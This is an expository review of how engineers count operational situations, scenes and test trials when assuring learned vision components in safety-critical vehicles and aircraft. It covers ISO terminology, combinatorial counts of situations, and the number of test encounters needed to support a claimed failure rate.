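# Counting operational situations and events when assuring learned vision in safety-critical systems

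## What counts as a situation, an event and a failure?

A learned vision component is software trained on example images to report what is in an image. Examples include programs that detect pedestrians from a car, read signals from a train cab, or mark suspect tissue in a medical scan. Where a wrong report can injure someone, the makers have to show before release that wrong reports will be rare enough. Much of that work involves counting the circumstances a component can encounter and the trials needed to support a claimed failure rate. Both counts depend on what engineers treat as a single circumstance or trial.

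*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the processing chain in an automated vehicle, where the component sits near the start. Perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. Planning software uses that list to steer and brake. The list can, for example, omit a pedestrian, label a pedestrian as a cyclist or give a pedestrian the wrong speed.

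Developers train the component on labelled images instead of writing rules for its behaviour because, as Hoss and colleagues explain, necessary and sufficient conditions capture only part of what a pedestrian is. For example, "upright, on two legs, walking" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child crouching over a dropped toy. The training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels, so the images take the place of a specification. This is hard to reconcile with ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, which assumes that engineers can specify everything a system should do. An inspector also cannot tell from the weights what the network will output for a new image, so Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) treat such networks as black boxes in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*.

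Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that even a black-box network gives the same output for the same image every time once it has stopped learning. The randomness is in which images it will encounter in operation.

### The vocabulary of the standards

Reading the code cannot settle whether such a component is safe, so its makers need another form of argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers break one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something they can measure or check. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous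 vehicles* (2026). An earlier UN draft on the same systems, summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also emphasised the stated environment.

That environment is usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. It consists of the road types, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. Even a very small ODD can require a large safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency-braking system for a driving simulator and limited it to single-lane rural asphalt, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The procedure they followed for the learned component's safety case calls for 34 separate items of evidence.

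The terms for what happens inside an ODD are easy to confuse. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even though nothing has broken, defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, with all objects, their states and their relations. A scenario is a sequence of related scenes over time. For example, a woman standing at a kerb is part of a scene, and the sequence in which she steps off, hesitates and walks on is a scenario.

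The older ISO 26262 defines two further terms. An operational situation is a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life. A hazardous event is the combination of such a situation with a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, applied these definitions to a driverless truck that shields road workers on the hard shoulder of a motorway, and found them vague. The first definition equates "situation" with "scenario", which researchers in automated driving carefully distinguish. The second leaves unclear whether an "event" is a moment or a period. Stolte and colleagues concluded that the standard means a period, although an engineer would expect a moment. They used "operational scenario" and "hazardous scenario" in place of the standard's terms.

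Another paper on the same truck, from the same institute, shows that the complaint was fair. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues took the standard's "situation" to mean a scene, meaning a single snapshot. ISO 21448 has since defined "event" as an occurrence at a point in time, such as a tree falling across the road 50 metres ahead.

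The choice of unit changes the count. A crossing that lasts ten seconds is one scenario, or a hundred scenes if the camera takes ten pictures a second. How finely a team divides situations can also change how much safety work a hazard requires. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event partly by exposure, meaning how often the situation arises. Bagschik and colleagues warn that very detailed scenes are each less probable, so they get a lower exposure rating and therefore a lower integrity level, the grade that determines how strict development must be. With fine enough divisions, a team could make every situation look negligible.

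A triggering condition is a condition of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour without any hardware or software fault. ISO gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the error, perhaps the angle of the sign or the light on it.

### Choosing the unit

To illustrate the choice of unit, suppose a shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route at 15 km/h. In ten hours of service, 2,000 pedestrians come into view, and on average one of them requires the shuttle to brake. The shuttle's camera takes ten frames (single images) a second at 752 by 480 pixels, the resolution Borg and colleagues used. The camera component must miss at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who require braking, a target that would have to come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

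| Unit | Number in ten hours | What an error rate in this unit describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | about 130 billion | how accurately the component labels parts of an image |
| Frame | 360,000 | how often a single image goes wrong |
| Pedestrian in view | 2,000 | how often the component overlooks anyone, near or far |
| Encounter | 1 | how often the component misses a pedestrian for whom the shuttle must brake |
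| Kilometre | 150 | risk over distance, on this route |
| Hour | 10 | risk over time, on this route and timetable |

An encounter is one occasion on which the vision component must perceive something correctly for the system to stay safe. If the shuttle's only encounter of the day is with a pedestrian and lasts five seconds, it spans 50 frames. A component that missed the pedestrian in all 50 frames and made no other mistake would be right in 99.986 percent of the day's frames, even though the shuttle would have hit the pedestrian.

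Hours and kilometres have the opposite weakness. They measure something the public cares about, and safety targets often use them. Hoss and colleagues, for example, cite a proposal that automated vehicles should suffer safety-critical failures no more than about once in a billion hours. But a rate per hour depends on how often the vehicle encounters people as well as on how good the component is. If the shuttle misses 1 person in 10,000 encounters and has one encounter every ten hours, it misses someone once in 100,000 hours. On a busy street with one encounter an hour, the same component misses someone once in 10,000 hours. If engineers count encounters instead, they can test the component to find its miss rate per encounter, measure the traffic to find the number of encounters per hour, and multiply the two. ISO allows either approach, and its examples of a validation target include an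 endurance run of a set number of hours and a set number of parking manoeuvres.

Counting by encounter is also a sensible way to judge when a mistake matters. A missed frame is harmless if the pedestrian is far off or out of the shuttle's path. It is usually harmless even when the pedestrian is close, because the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame, keeps a recently detected pedestrian on its list through short gaps. A run of missed frames becomes a failure when it leaves the shuttle too little time to brake.

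In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how many missed detections could cause a crash when a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Their lidar detector ran at ten frames a second, and the tracker dropped the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. They found by calculation and simulation that, in the worst case, a further 0.48 seconds without braking led to a crash. This adds five frames, so fewer than 14 misses in one approach could not cause a crash. Even 18 misses might not cause one if they came in two separate runs of nine, because the tracker would have time to recover.

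A small difference in the miss rate per frame can become a large difference per encounter. Salay and colleagues put the detector's miss rate at no more than 6.7 percent of frames in ordinary scenes and 11 percent in crowded ones, after adding a margin for sampling error. They then calculated the chance of at least 14 misses during the longest approach, which lasted 55 frames. The calculation assumed that misses in different frames are independent, which is seldom true of successive images of one car. The chance was about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones, a roughly 180-fold increase, although the miss rate per frame had less than doubled.

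Salvi and colleagues later adopted the nine-plus-five rule for a camera-based detector, but their safety calculation conservatively counted every missed frame as a crash. Their result was about 5 crashes per 10,000 frames of driving, compared with about 2 per 10 million for Salay and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the detectors and road images also differed, but much of the gap must come from what each team counted as a failure.

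The same translation works in aviation. Pai studied a camera system that warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allowed it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system has 12 images in which to find the sign and confirms it once 6 of them contain a detection. Assuming again that images are independent, a detector that misses the sign in 10 percent of images meets the target, and the limit is about 12.4 percent. A requirement that seems extreme per encounter is therefore lenient per image, but only if the misses are scattered across encounters. If the detector missed one sign in ten in every image and found the rest in every image, its miss rate per image would still be 10 percent, but the system would miss a tenth of all signs.

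Encounters have drawbacks as a unit. Testers must decide what counts as one encounter before they start counting, since a family of four crossing together could be one encounter or four. What counts as a failure also depends on the tracker, the brakes and the speed limit, so a change to any of these can make a harmless run of misses dangerous. Encounters are also suited only to counting missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues analysed "ghost braking" as well, in which the vehicle brakes hard for a pedestrian who does not exist. Such false alarms can occur in any frame without an encounter, so they need to be counted per image, per hour or per kilometre. For missed pedestrians, the encounter is still the best unit available, because each failed encounter is one occasion on which a person is in danger.

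### Failure probability and two kinds of testing

With the unit settled, the shuttle's target becomes a statement about probability. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which different situations occur in real operation: so many encounters in daylight, so many at night, so many in rain. The failure probability is the chance that the component fails in an encounter drawn at random from that operation. Pai writes it as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

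failure probability = Σ P(*x*) · e(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs, and e(*x*) is 1 if the component gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. For the shuttle, *x* is a whole encounter.

The formula shows that a failure probability depends on both the component and the place where it operates. Suppose the shuttle's component misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000 by day and 1 in 400 at night, and 2 percent of encounters happen at night. Overall it misses 0.99 in 10,000, which just meets the target. If the operator extends the evening timetable and the night share rises to 4 percent, the overall rate rises to 1.48 in 10,000, and the shuttle fails its target even though its software hasn't changed.

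Testers can give only an upper limit on the failure probability, with a confidence level, because no finite test reveals the exact value. A limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence means that a component with a higher failure probability would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the probability that the shuttle is safe. ISO's definition of validation requires "a sufficient level of confidence" but gives no figure.

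Such a claim also needs the right kind of test. Engineers who test to find faults stage difficult cases, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk, half hidden behind a parked van. A miss is useful because it shows them what to repair. If the component misses 30 of 1,000 such pedestrians, they can't conclude that it misses 3 percent in service, because they chose the cases for their difficulty. Engineers who test to estimate a failure probability must draw encounters in the proportions of the operational profile, or correct for any departure from it, even though most of those encounters will be routine.

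In the ISO 21448 process, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, a developer first verifies that the system copes with known hazardous scenarios. The developer then validates the system by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimating how likely the system is to meet those that remain. A long list of passed scenarios satisfies the verification step, but it doesn't give a failure probability unless the developer also knows how often each scenario occurs on the road and how often scenarios occur that are not on the list.

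## How many situations can a vision component face?

A list of passed scenarios would be enough to assure a vision component if it contained every scenario the component could meet. The list's length depends on how its makers describe the world. Published counts, all calculated with the same rule of arithmetic, run from 32 situations to 10³⁹ images.

### The product rule

If one condition has five possible values and another also has five, the two have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. For example, the weather might be clear, overcast, rainy, foggy or snowy, and the light might come from a high sun, a low sun, dusk, street lamps or headlights alone. Each further condition multiplies the total again, so *k* conditions with *v* values each have

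N = *v*ᵏ

combinations. Twenty conditions with five values each have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A tester who tried one combination a second would need about three million years.

A street can present many more than twenty conditions. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik list pages of factors that mattered in autonomous-vehicle projects, including glare, icing, water-filled potholes, funeral processions and insects smashed on a sensor. They arrange the factors along four axes: the operating environment, the objects and events to detect, the vehicle's manoeuvres and the handling of faults. They argue that developers must deal with every combination across the four axes, either by excluding it from the intended operation or by making sure the vehicle can cope with it. They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a large fleet will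 encounter unlikely combinations quite often.

Koopman and Fratrik expect their own list to be incomplete. Under the product rule, a team that overlooks one condition with five possible values, and happens to hold it constant in every test, covers at most a fifth of the combinations.

Test designers still multiply this way. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses 21 driving behaviours with six layers of operating conditions, one of which includes weather, light and road friction. If each layer had only ten settings, there would be 21 million families of scenarios.

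### Objects, occlusion and time

Objects, unlike weather, can be almost anywhere in a scene. Suppose the area in front of the shuttle is divided into 20 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of object, such as an adult, a child, a cyclist or a parked van. With ten possible states for each position, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements. If every arrangement can occur under each of the 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations of conditions, the total is 9.5 × 10³³.

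This count treats two adults who swap places as the same scene. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, made a similar choice when they wrote a program to generate motorway scenes from German road-design guidelines. Three cars on a three-lane motorway in good weather gave 1,016 scenes, counting the manoeuvres each car could make. Counting the cars as distinct would have more than tripled that total. The program also generated 652 empty road layouts. If each layout allowed as many arrangements of cars, there would be about 660,000 scenes, all with three cars and good weather.

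Objects also hide one another. If a pedestrian's outline is divided into ten patches, each either visible or hidden, the pedestrian can appear in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Some of these patterns follow from objects already counted, such as the parked van. Others come from things too small to have their own position, such as an umbrella or a shopping bag.

There are far more scenarios than scenes, because a scenario is a sequence of scenes. The shuttle's five-second encounter spans 50 frames. If any of the 10²⁰ scenes could follow any other, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Nearly all of these are physically impossible, since a pedestrian can't cross the road in a tenth of a second. Even if each scene could lead to only three others (the pedestrian walks on, stops or turns back), there would still be 10²⁰ × 3⁴⁹ sequences, or about 2.4 × 10⁴³.

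*SafePlanner* (2026), a method for testing the planning software of automated vehicles, limits the number of cases by leaving moving objects out of its scenes, because including them would increase that number exponentially. Only 80 possible transitions between scenes remain, and the method handles the behaviour of other road users separately. This works for a planner, but a pedestrian detector has to be tested on scenes that contain pedestrians.

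### Yuille and Liu's argument

In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) applied the same reasoning to images. They imagined a graphics program that draws a single object from 13 parameters, such as camera position, lighting and surface texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. A person who sees 30 images a second sees roughly 10⁹ in a year, so seeing them all would take about 10³⁰ years.

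Real scenes vary even more, because they contain many objects in many arrangements, and the objects can hide parts of one another. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter version of the argument in The Gradient, describes the set of real-world images as "combinatorially large".

Developers usually train a network on one random sample of images and test it on another, assuming that both samples are large enough to represent the world. Yuille and Liu argue that no sample can be large enough when the set of possible images is combinatorially large. Developers must then find ways to train the network on a finite set so that it works on the rest, and to test whether it does using only a finite set. For testing, Yuille and Liu suggest looking for the worst cases instead of measuring average performance, much as engineers look for the weak points of an aeroplane.

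The arithmetic alone doesn't show that a network will fail on images it has never seen. People also see only a tiny share of all possible images, and Yuille and Liu acknowledge that human vision copes. Their case against networks therefore needs evidence that unfamiliar combinations cause mistakes, and they offer several examples. In one, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in a jungle. The network mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird, presumably because its training images had seldom shown monkeys with guitars or guitars in jungles. The example dates from 2018, and a developer still has to establish whether each network generalises to new combinations.

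Yuille and Liu make an exception for medical images, where they expect networks to be extremely successful because the context varies so little. The pancreas is always very close to the duodenum. In terms of the product rule, anatomy fixes most of the positions, so they no longer multiply the total. The same is partly true for a shuttle on a fixed route, since the kerbs and buildings stay where they are, but the positions of people and parked vans still vary. The medical exception also applies only to context, and Yuille and Liu include a missed tumour among the rare mistakes that could have disastrous consequences.

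### How hazard analysis multiplies the count

Safety engineers have to consider what might go wrong in each scene, so the number of cases is the number of scenes multiplied by the number of possible malfunctions. Bagschik and colleagues multiplied the two for their driverless hard-shoulder truck. When it drives itself, the truck only follows a leading vehicle, at up to 10 km/h. It has four operating modes, one of which is ordinary driving by a human.

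To find the malfunctions, they drew a graph of the truck's skills, such as perceiving lane boundaries, selecting the relevant object and planning a path. They then combined each skill with keywords, a technique the chemical industry developed to study its plants. For perception, the keywords included "nonexistent", "erroneous" and "too large", so one malfunction might be a reported speed that is too large. They identified 37 malfunctions this way.

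The scene descriptions were coarse. The hard shoulder could be empty, hold a solid object such as a car, or hold a vulnerable one such as a person. The truck could be stationary or driving at 10 or 80 km/h. Road width, curvature and weather were each either "valid" or "invalid", meaning inside or outside the system's design limits. These five items have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, and with the remaining details, such as the type of road edge, the paper reports 145 scenes. A database combined the scenes with the malfunctions and modes and discarded impossible or irrelevant combinations, and experts judged the rest.

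| Operating mode | Events generated | Relevant | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (human driver) | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow (long gap to the leading vehicle) | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled (short gap, for passing slip roads) | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

The paper gives the figures for each mode, and the totals are their sums. (The 5,328 events in each mode are 37 malfunctions times 144 scenes, one fewer than the paper reports.)

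A filter in the database removed 93 percent of the events. Many were nonsensical, such as a failure to recognise an object on an empty hard shoulder. In each automated mode, 2,664 events had the truck driving at 80 km/h, which it does only when a human is driving. The filter also applied the ISO 26262 convention of considering one failure at a time. The 37 malfunctions form 666 pairs, so an analysis of double failures would have started with 18 times as many combinations.

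Experts in the same project also analysed the truck without generating combinations by computer. Stolte and colleagues published the resulting table, which has entries numbered up to 52 and led to 17 safety goals. The generated list is longer largely because many of its events lead to the same hazard with the same rating. Stolte and colleagues warned that a short list written by experts may leave something out. Bagschik and colleagues could not prove that the generated list was complete either, and they knew of no way to measure completeness.

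For city traffic, this multiplication gives an unmanageable number of events. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, reduced the number by counting only behaviour that an outside observer could see. They used six main deviations, in which the vehicle either fails to accelerate, brake or change direction when it should, or does one of these improperly. Poor lane detection, a badly planned path and a faulty steering signal can all make a car drift into oncoming traffic, so they count as one deviation instead of three malfunctions. With six deviations in place of 37 malfunctions, the hard-shoulder truck would have had 3,456 events instead of 21,312.

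This saves work in an early analysis of the whole vehicle. It is less useful to the people responsible for the camera, because an undetected pedestrian and a broken brake now appear under the same heading, "absence of required deceleration".

### How fine should the division be?

The hard-shoulder truck's count is small partly because it uses only two values for weather. With ten, the same procedure would have generated 106,560 events. Yuille and Liu's count is even more sensitive to such choices, because all 13 parameters change together. Ten values per parameter give 10¹³ images, while two give 8,192.

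| Values per condition | 5 conditions | 13 conditions | 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 8,192 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 1.2 billion | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ | 10⁶⁰ |

Every row describes the same world, so none of these figures is *the* number of situations. Even 10³⁹ is not an upper limit. If the shuttle's camera records 256 shades of grey in each of its 360,960 pixels, it can produce 256³⁶⁰⁹⁶⁰ different images, a number with about 869,000 digits. Almost all would look like television static. The number is still finite, although engineers often call the range of situations infinite.

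A team that divides situations coarsely enough can test every one on its list. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a simulated drone that surveys an underground mine. They chose five yes-or-no conditions, which give 2⁵ = 32 combinations: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether an obstacle blocks its path, whether it must fly near a wall, whether the lights are on, and whether a person is present. In total darkness the drone flew on for a while, turned a corner and then hit a bar, so testing even a coarse grid can expose a serious weakness.

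A team could complete all 32 tests and still not know how the component performs in dim light or in dust, which is not on the grid. The fuller description of the mine, which includes dust, moisture, methane and wall materials, yields thousands of combinations. Proma and colleagues regarded any such description as a selection from a limitless space, yet they considered it often infeasible to simulate even all the combinations in that selection.

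*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how dividing a range more finely covers more of it but requires more tests. A coarse grid also relies on the assumption that the properties of interest change smoothly between tested values. If a detector works at 10 and 12 metres, a tester assumes that it also works at 11.

This assumption can fail for learned vision. Yuille and Liu report a test in which researchers showed a detector a computer-generated sofa from different angles and scored the detector by average precision, which reaches 1 when it finds every object without false alarms. The detector scored 1.0 with the camera raised to 30 degrees and 0.1 at 60 degrees from the same side. The grid included both angles, so the testers could see that the score fell between them, but they would have needed a finer grid to find out where. They would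 have missed the drop entirely if they had tested only at 30 degrees.

### Impossible and irrelevant combinations

The product rule counts many situations that never occur, because conditions constrain one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives the examples of a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. The product rule ignores these constraints, so it includes impossible cases such as a car turning on the spot at 100 km/h. Engineers can remove such cases if they know the constraints, but the same paper describes many of the connections between conditions as almost impossible to define in advance, particularly where they depend on something as complex as the weather.

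Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, give an example of how much constraints can reduce the number of situations. They edited 7,481 road photographs to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from none to full, which gives 9⁵ = 59,049 possible combinations. They allowed only one kind of falling precipitation at a time, which reduced the number to 12,393, and varied at most three factors at once, which reduced it to 4,201. The first rule excludes sleet, in which rain and snow fall together, and the second was a decision about how much to test.

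Constraints therefore help with small products but make little difference to very large ones. Even if only one in a billion of Yuille and Liu's images could occur in reality, 10³⁰ would remain.

A better objection is that some differences between situations do not affect the detector. The colour of a parked van may not matter, nor may the arrangement of leaves on the pavement. Testers can then group situations that differ only in such ways into one situation class, treat them as alike, and test a few of them. Bagschik and colleagues proposed something similar for the hard-shoulder truck, since the width of the road does not affect how well the truck accelerates. They also recognised that it is difficult to prove that the grouping has not hidden a hazardous event.

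Grouping is easier when the system behaves consistently. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes autopilot properties that let a limited number of critical tests represent a very large number of others. A pass in the most demanding case then covers the easier ones. The sofa detector's scores did not rise or fall steadily with camera angle. From one side, it scored 0.71 with the camera level, 1.0 at 30 degrees and 0.1 at 60 degrees, so neither the lowest nor the highest view could represent the one in between.

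To measure how far situations can be grouped, Li and colleagues ran three vehicle detectors on all 4,201 weather settings and checked whether each detector reached a required score based on missed vehicles and false alarms. Neighbouring settings often gave similar scores. When three factors varied, a program that chose each test using earlier results needed on average only about 69 of the 729 settings to locate the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weather with small error.

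Which ones were redundant depended on the detector. One detector met the requirement in 3,007 settings, another in 2,266 and the third in 489. In moderate fog with the strongest darkening, only the detector with the best clear-weather score fell short. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's, the share of wrong predictions rose from about 1 percent to 34.5 percent. A team therefore can't simply reuse the situation classes from an earlier product, and retraining a detector could change them too. The scores were also totals over thousands of photographs, so one overlooked pedestrian would barely affect them.

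### Why a useful list cannot be complete

Li and colleagues tested every setting on their list, which was possible because the traffic in the photographs stayed the same. The shuttle's developers must account for traffic that changes. They might describe a pedestrian by distance and position across the road, with ten values each, and by body size, posture, brightness of clothing and the part of the body that is hidden, with five values each. That makes 62,500 kinds of pedestrian. Background, light level, direction of the sun and weather, with five values each, make 625 kinds of surroundings. Multiplying the two gives about 39 million encounters.

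A crew staging one of these encounters every five minutes, day and night, would need about 370 years to stage them all. A simulator running 100 a second would finish in less than five days, so the developers could run every encounter with a lone pedestrian, provided they trusted the simulator.

If a family of three stands at the kerb and each member can be any of the 62,500 kinds, the number of encounters rises to about 2.5 × 10¹⁶, even if the developers ignore who stands where. The simulator would need 800 years to run them all at a million encounters a second. The description still omits cyclists and movement, and it does not distinguish a plain dark coat from a patterned one.

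The developers could merge classes until the list was short enough. Every merger assumes that the detector treats the merged situations alike, and the more they merge, the less they learn from a pass about the rest of the class. But if they divide the classes finely enough for a pass to be informative, the list becomes too long to finish. This judgement is about open streets and might not hold for a camera above a conveyor belt, with one type of part under a constant lamp. For driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every conceivable situation and instead requires the tests to cover all the essential scenarios, which the developers then have to identify.

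## How many tests does a failure-rate claim need?

The shuttle's developers can't test every situation, but they can still make a claim about the failure probability if they have enough encounters drawn at random from real operation. A short calculation shows how many they need.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose the component misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The chance of getting through one encounter without a miss is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers want to rule out failure probabilities above 1 in 10,000. They therefore choose *n* so that a component exactly at that limit would have only a small chance, α, of passing:

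(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, which gives *n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05. With *p* = 0.0001 the formula gives 29,956 encounters without a miss.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so 95 percent confidence requires *n* to be about 3/*p*. For 99 percent confidence, *n* is about 4.6/*p*, and for 50 percent it is only about 0.7/*p*. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for vehicle components, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016).

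The shuttle meets a pedestrian it must brake for once every ten hours, so 29,956 encounters take about 300,000 hours. One shuttle running day and night would need 34 years, and twenty shuttles running 5,000 hours a year each would need three. A target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many encounters. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* mentions a train system that detects people on the track with a sensitivity of 99.9999 percent. To support that figure, a tester would need about three million encounters with people on the track and no misses.

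### When failures occur

A test that allows no misses is the shortest possible, but good components often fail it. If the shuttle's component misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. Its miss rate would have to be 4.3 times lower than the permitted rate for it to have an even chance of passing.

The developers can allow a few misses if they run a longer test. They then need enough encounters that a component whose failure rate equals the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of staying within the allowed number of misses.

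| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Hours of driving | Chance that a component twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 1.05 million | 57% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 1.94 million | 82% |

Testers have to set the number of allowed misses in advance. If they start with a limit of zero and extend the test after each miss, a bad component gets several chances to pass, and the overall risk of accepting it rises above 5 percent.

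A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* limits the chance of accepting a bad component and the chance of rejecting a good one together. If *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure probability and *p*₁ the one the developers expect, they need

*n* ≥ (*a*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + *b*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution: *a* is 0.84 for a 20 percent chance of rejecting a good component, and *b* is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad one. A component expected to be twice as good as required needs about 200,000 encounters, close to the last row of the table. A component expected to be only 10 percent better than required needs about six million, because the developers have to tell two very similar rates apart.

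Measuring the failure probability takes more tests than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, requires about 96 failures. A component that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would need about 960,000 encounters to produce that many failures.

### Why the number of situations drops out

In the formula, *n* depends only on the confidence level and the failure probability, not on the number of situations. One description of the shuttle's surroundings gives 39 million different encounters with a lone pedestrian and 2.5 × 10¹⁶ with a family of three. The developers need 29,956 random encounters in either case.

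Opinion polls work the same way. To estimate a party's support to within three percentage points at 95 percent confidence, a pollster needs about 1,070 people, whether the country has five million voters or 300 million. In a town of 10,000, the pollster would still need about 960. Accuracy depends on how many people answer and how the pollster picks them. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample includes a large part of it.

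This is possible because the failure probability is an average over every situation the shuttle can meet. Encounters drawn at random from operation include each situation, on average, in proportion to how often it occurs, so nobody has to list the situations. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a miss, the chance of seeing no misses in 29,956 randomly drawn encounters is 5 percent, whether the misses come from one kind of situation or a billion.

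This smaller number of tests is enough only if the encounters are a representative sample of operation. The result also applies only to the average over that operation, so it doesn't show how the component performs in fog.

### Frames are not separate trials

Developers facing a 300,000-hour wait for encounters may want to count camera frames instead. The shuttle's camera takes ten frames a second, so 1,000 encounters of ten seconds each yield 100,000 frames of pedestrians. If each frame were an independent trial and the component missed none, the developers could claim a miss rate of at most 3 per 100,000 frames.

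But the 100 frames of one encounter show the same person, coat, wall and lighting. If the component finds the person in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, ρ, between results in the same encounter. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

The effect on the sample follows from the variance, the measure of how much an average would fluctuate from one test to another. If single frames have variance σ², the sum of *m* frames from one encounter has variance *m*σ² from the frames themselves, plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs of frames that vary together. The total is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. A sample of *N* frames is therefore worth only

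*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent frames, a number called the effective sample size. With *N* = 100,000, *m* = 100 and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1,980. The limit on the miss rate per frame rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000.

A faster camera would barely help. At 100 frames a second, the same encounters would yield a million frames but an effective sample size of only 1,998, and no frame rate could raise that above 2,000 at this correlation. More encounters do help, because each brings a new pedestrian. The formula is a simplification, since it assumes the same correlation between all pairs of frames, while neighbouring frames are usually more alike than frames several seconds apart.

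Encounters can be correlated too. On a fixed route, the shuttle may meet the same commuters at the same crossing every morning. If it meets 300 people 100 times each, and the correlation between encounters with the same person is only 0.1, the 30,000 encounters have an effective sample size of about 2,750. The developers would have to count people as well as encounters, and collect data from enough different people.

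### Ultra-high reliability

For some targets, no realistic number of trials is enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where a common requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A single failure is also too little evidence for a reliable estimate, so testing would have to run even longer.

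Their calculation treats the software as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and has the same probability of failing on each one. They add that testing would take even longer if the probability changed over the mission.

Testing may still take impractically long if developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet that requirement after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third fault.

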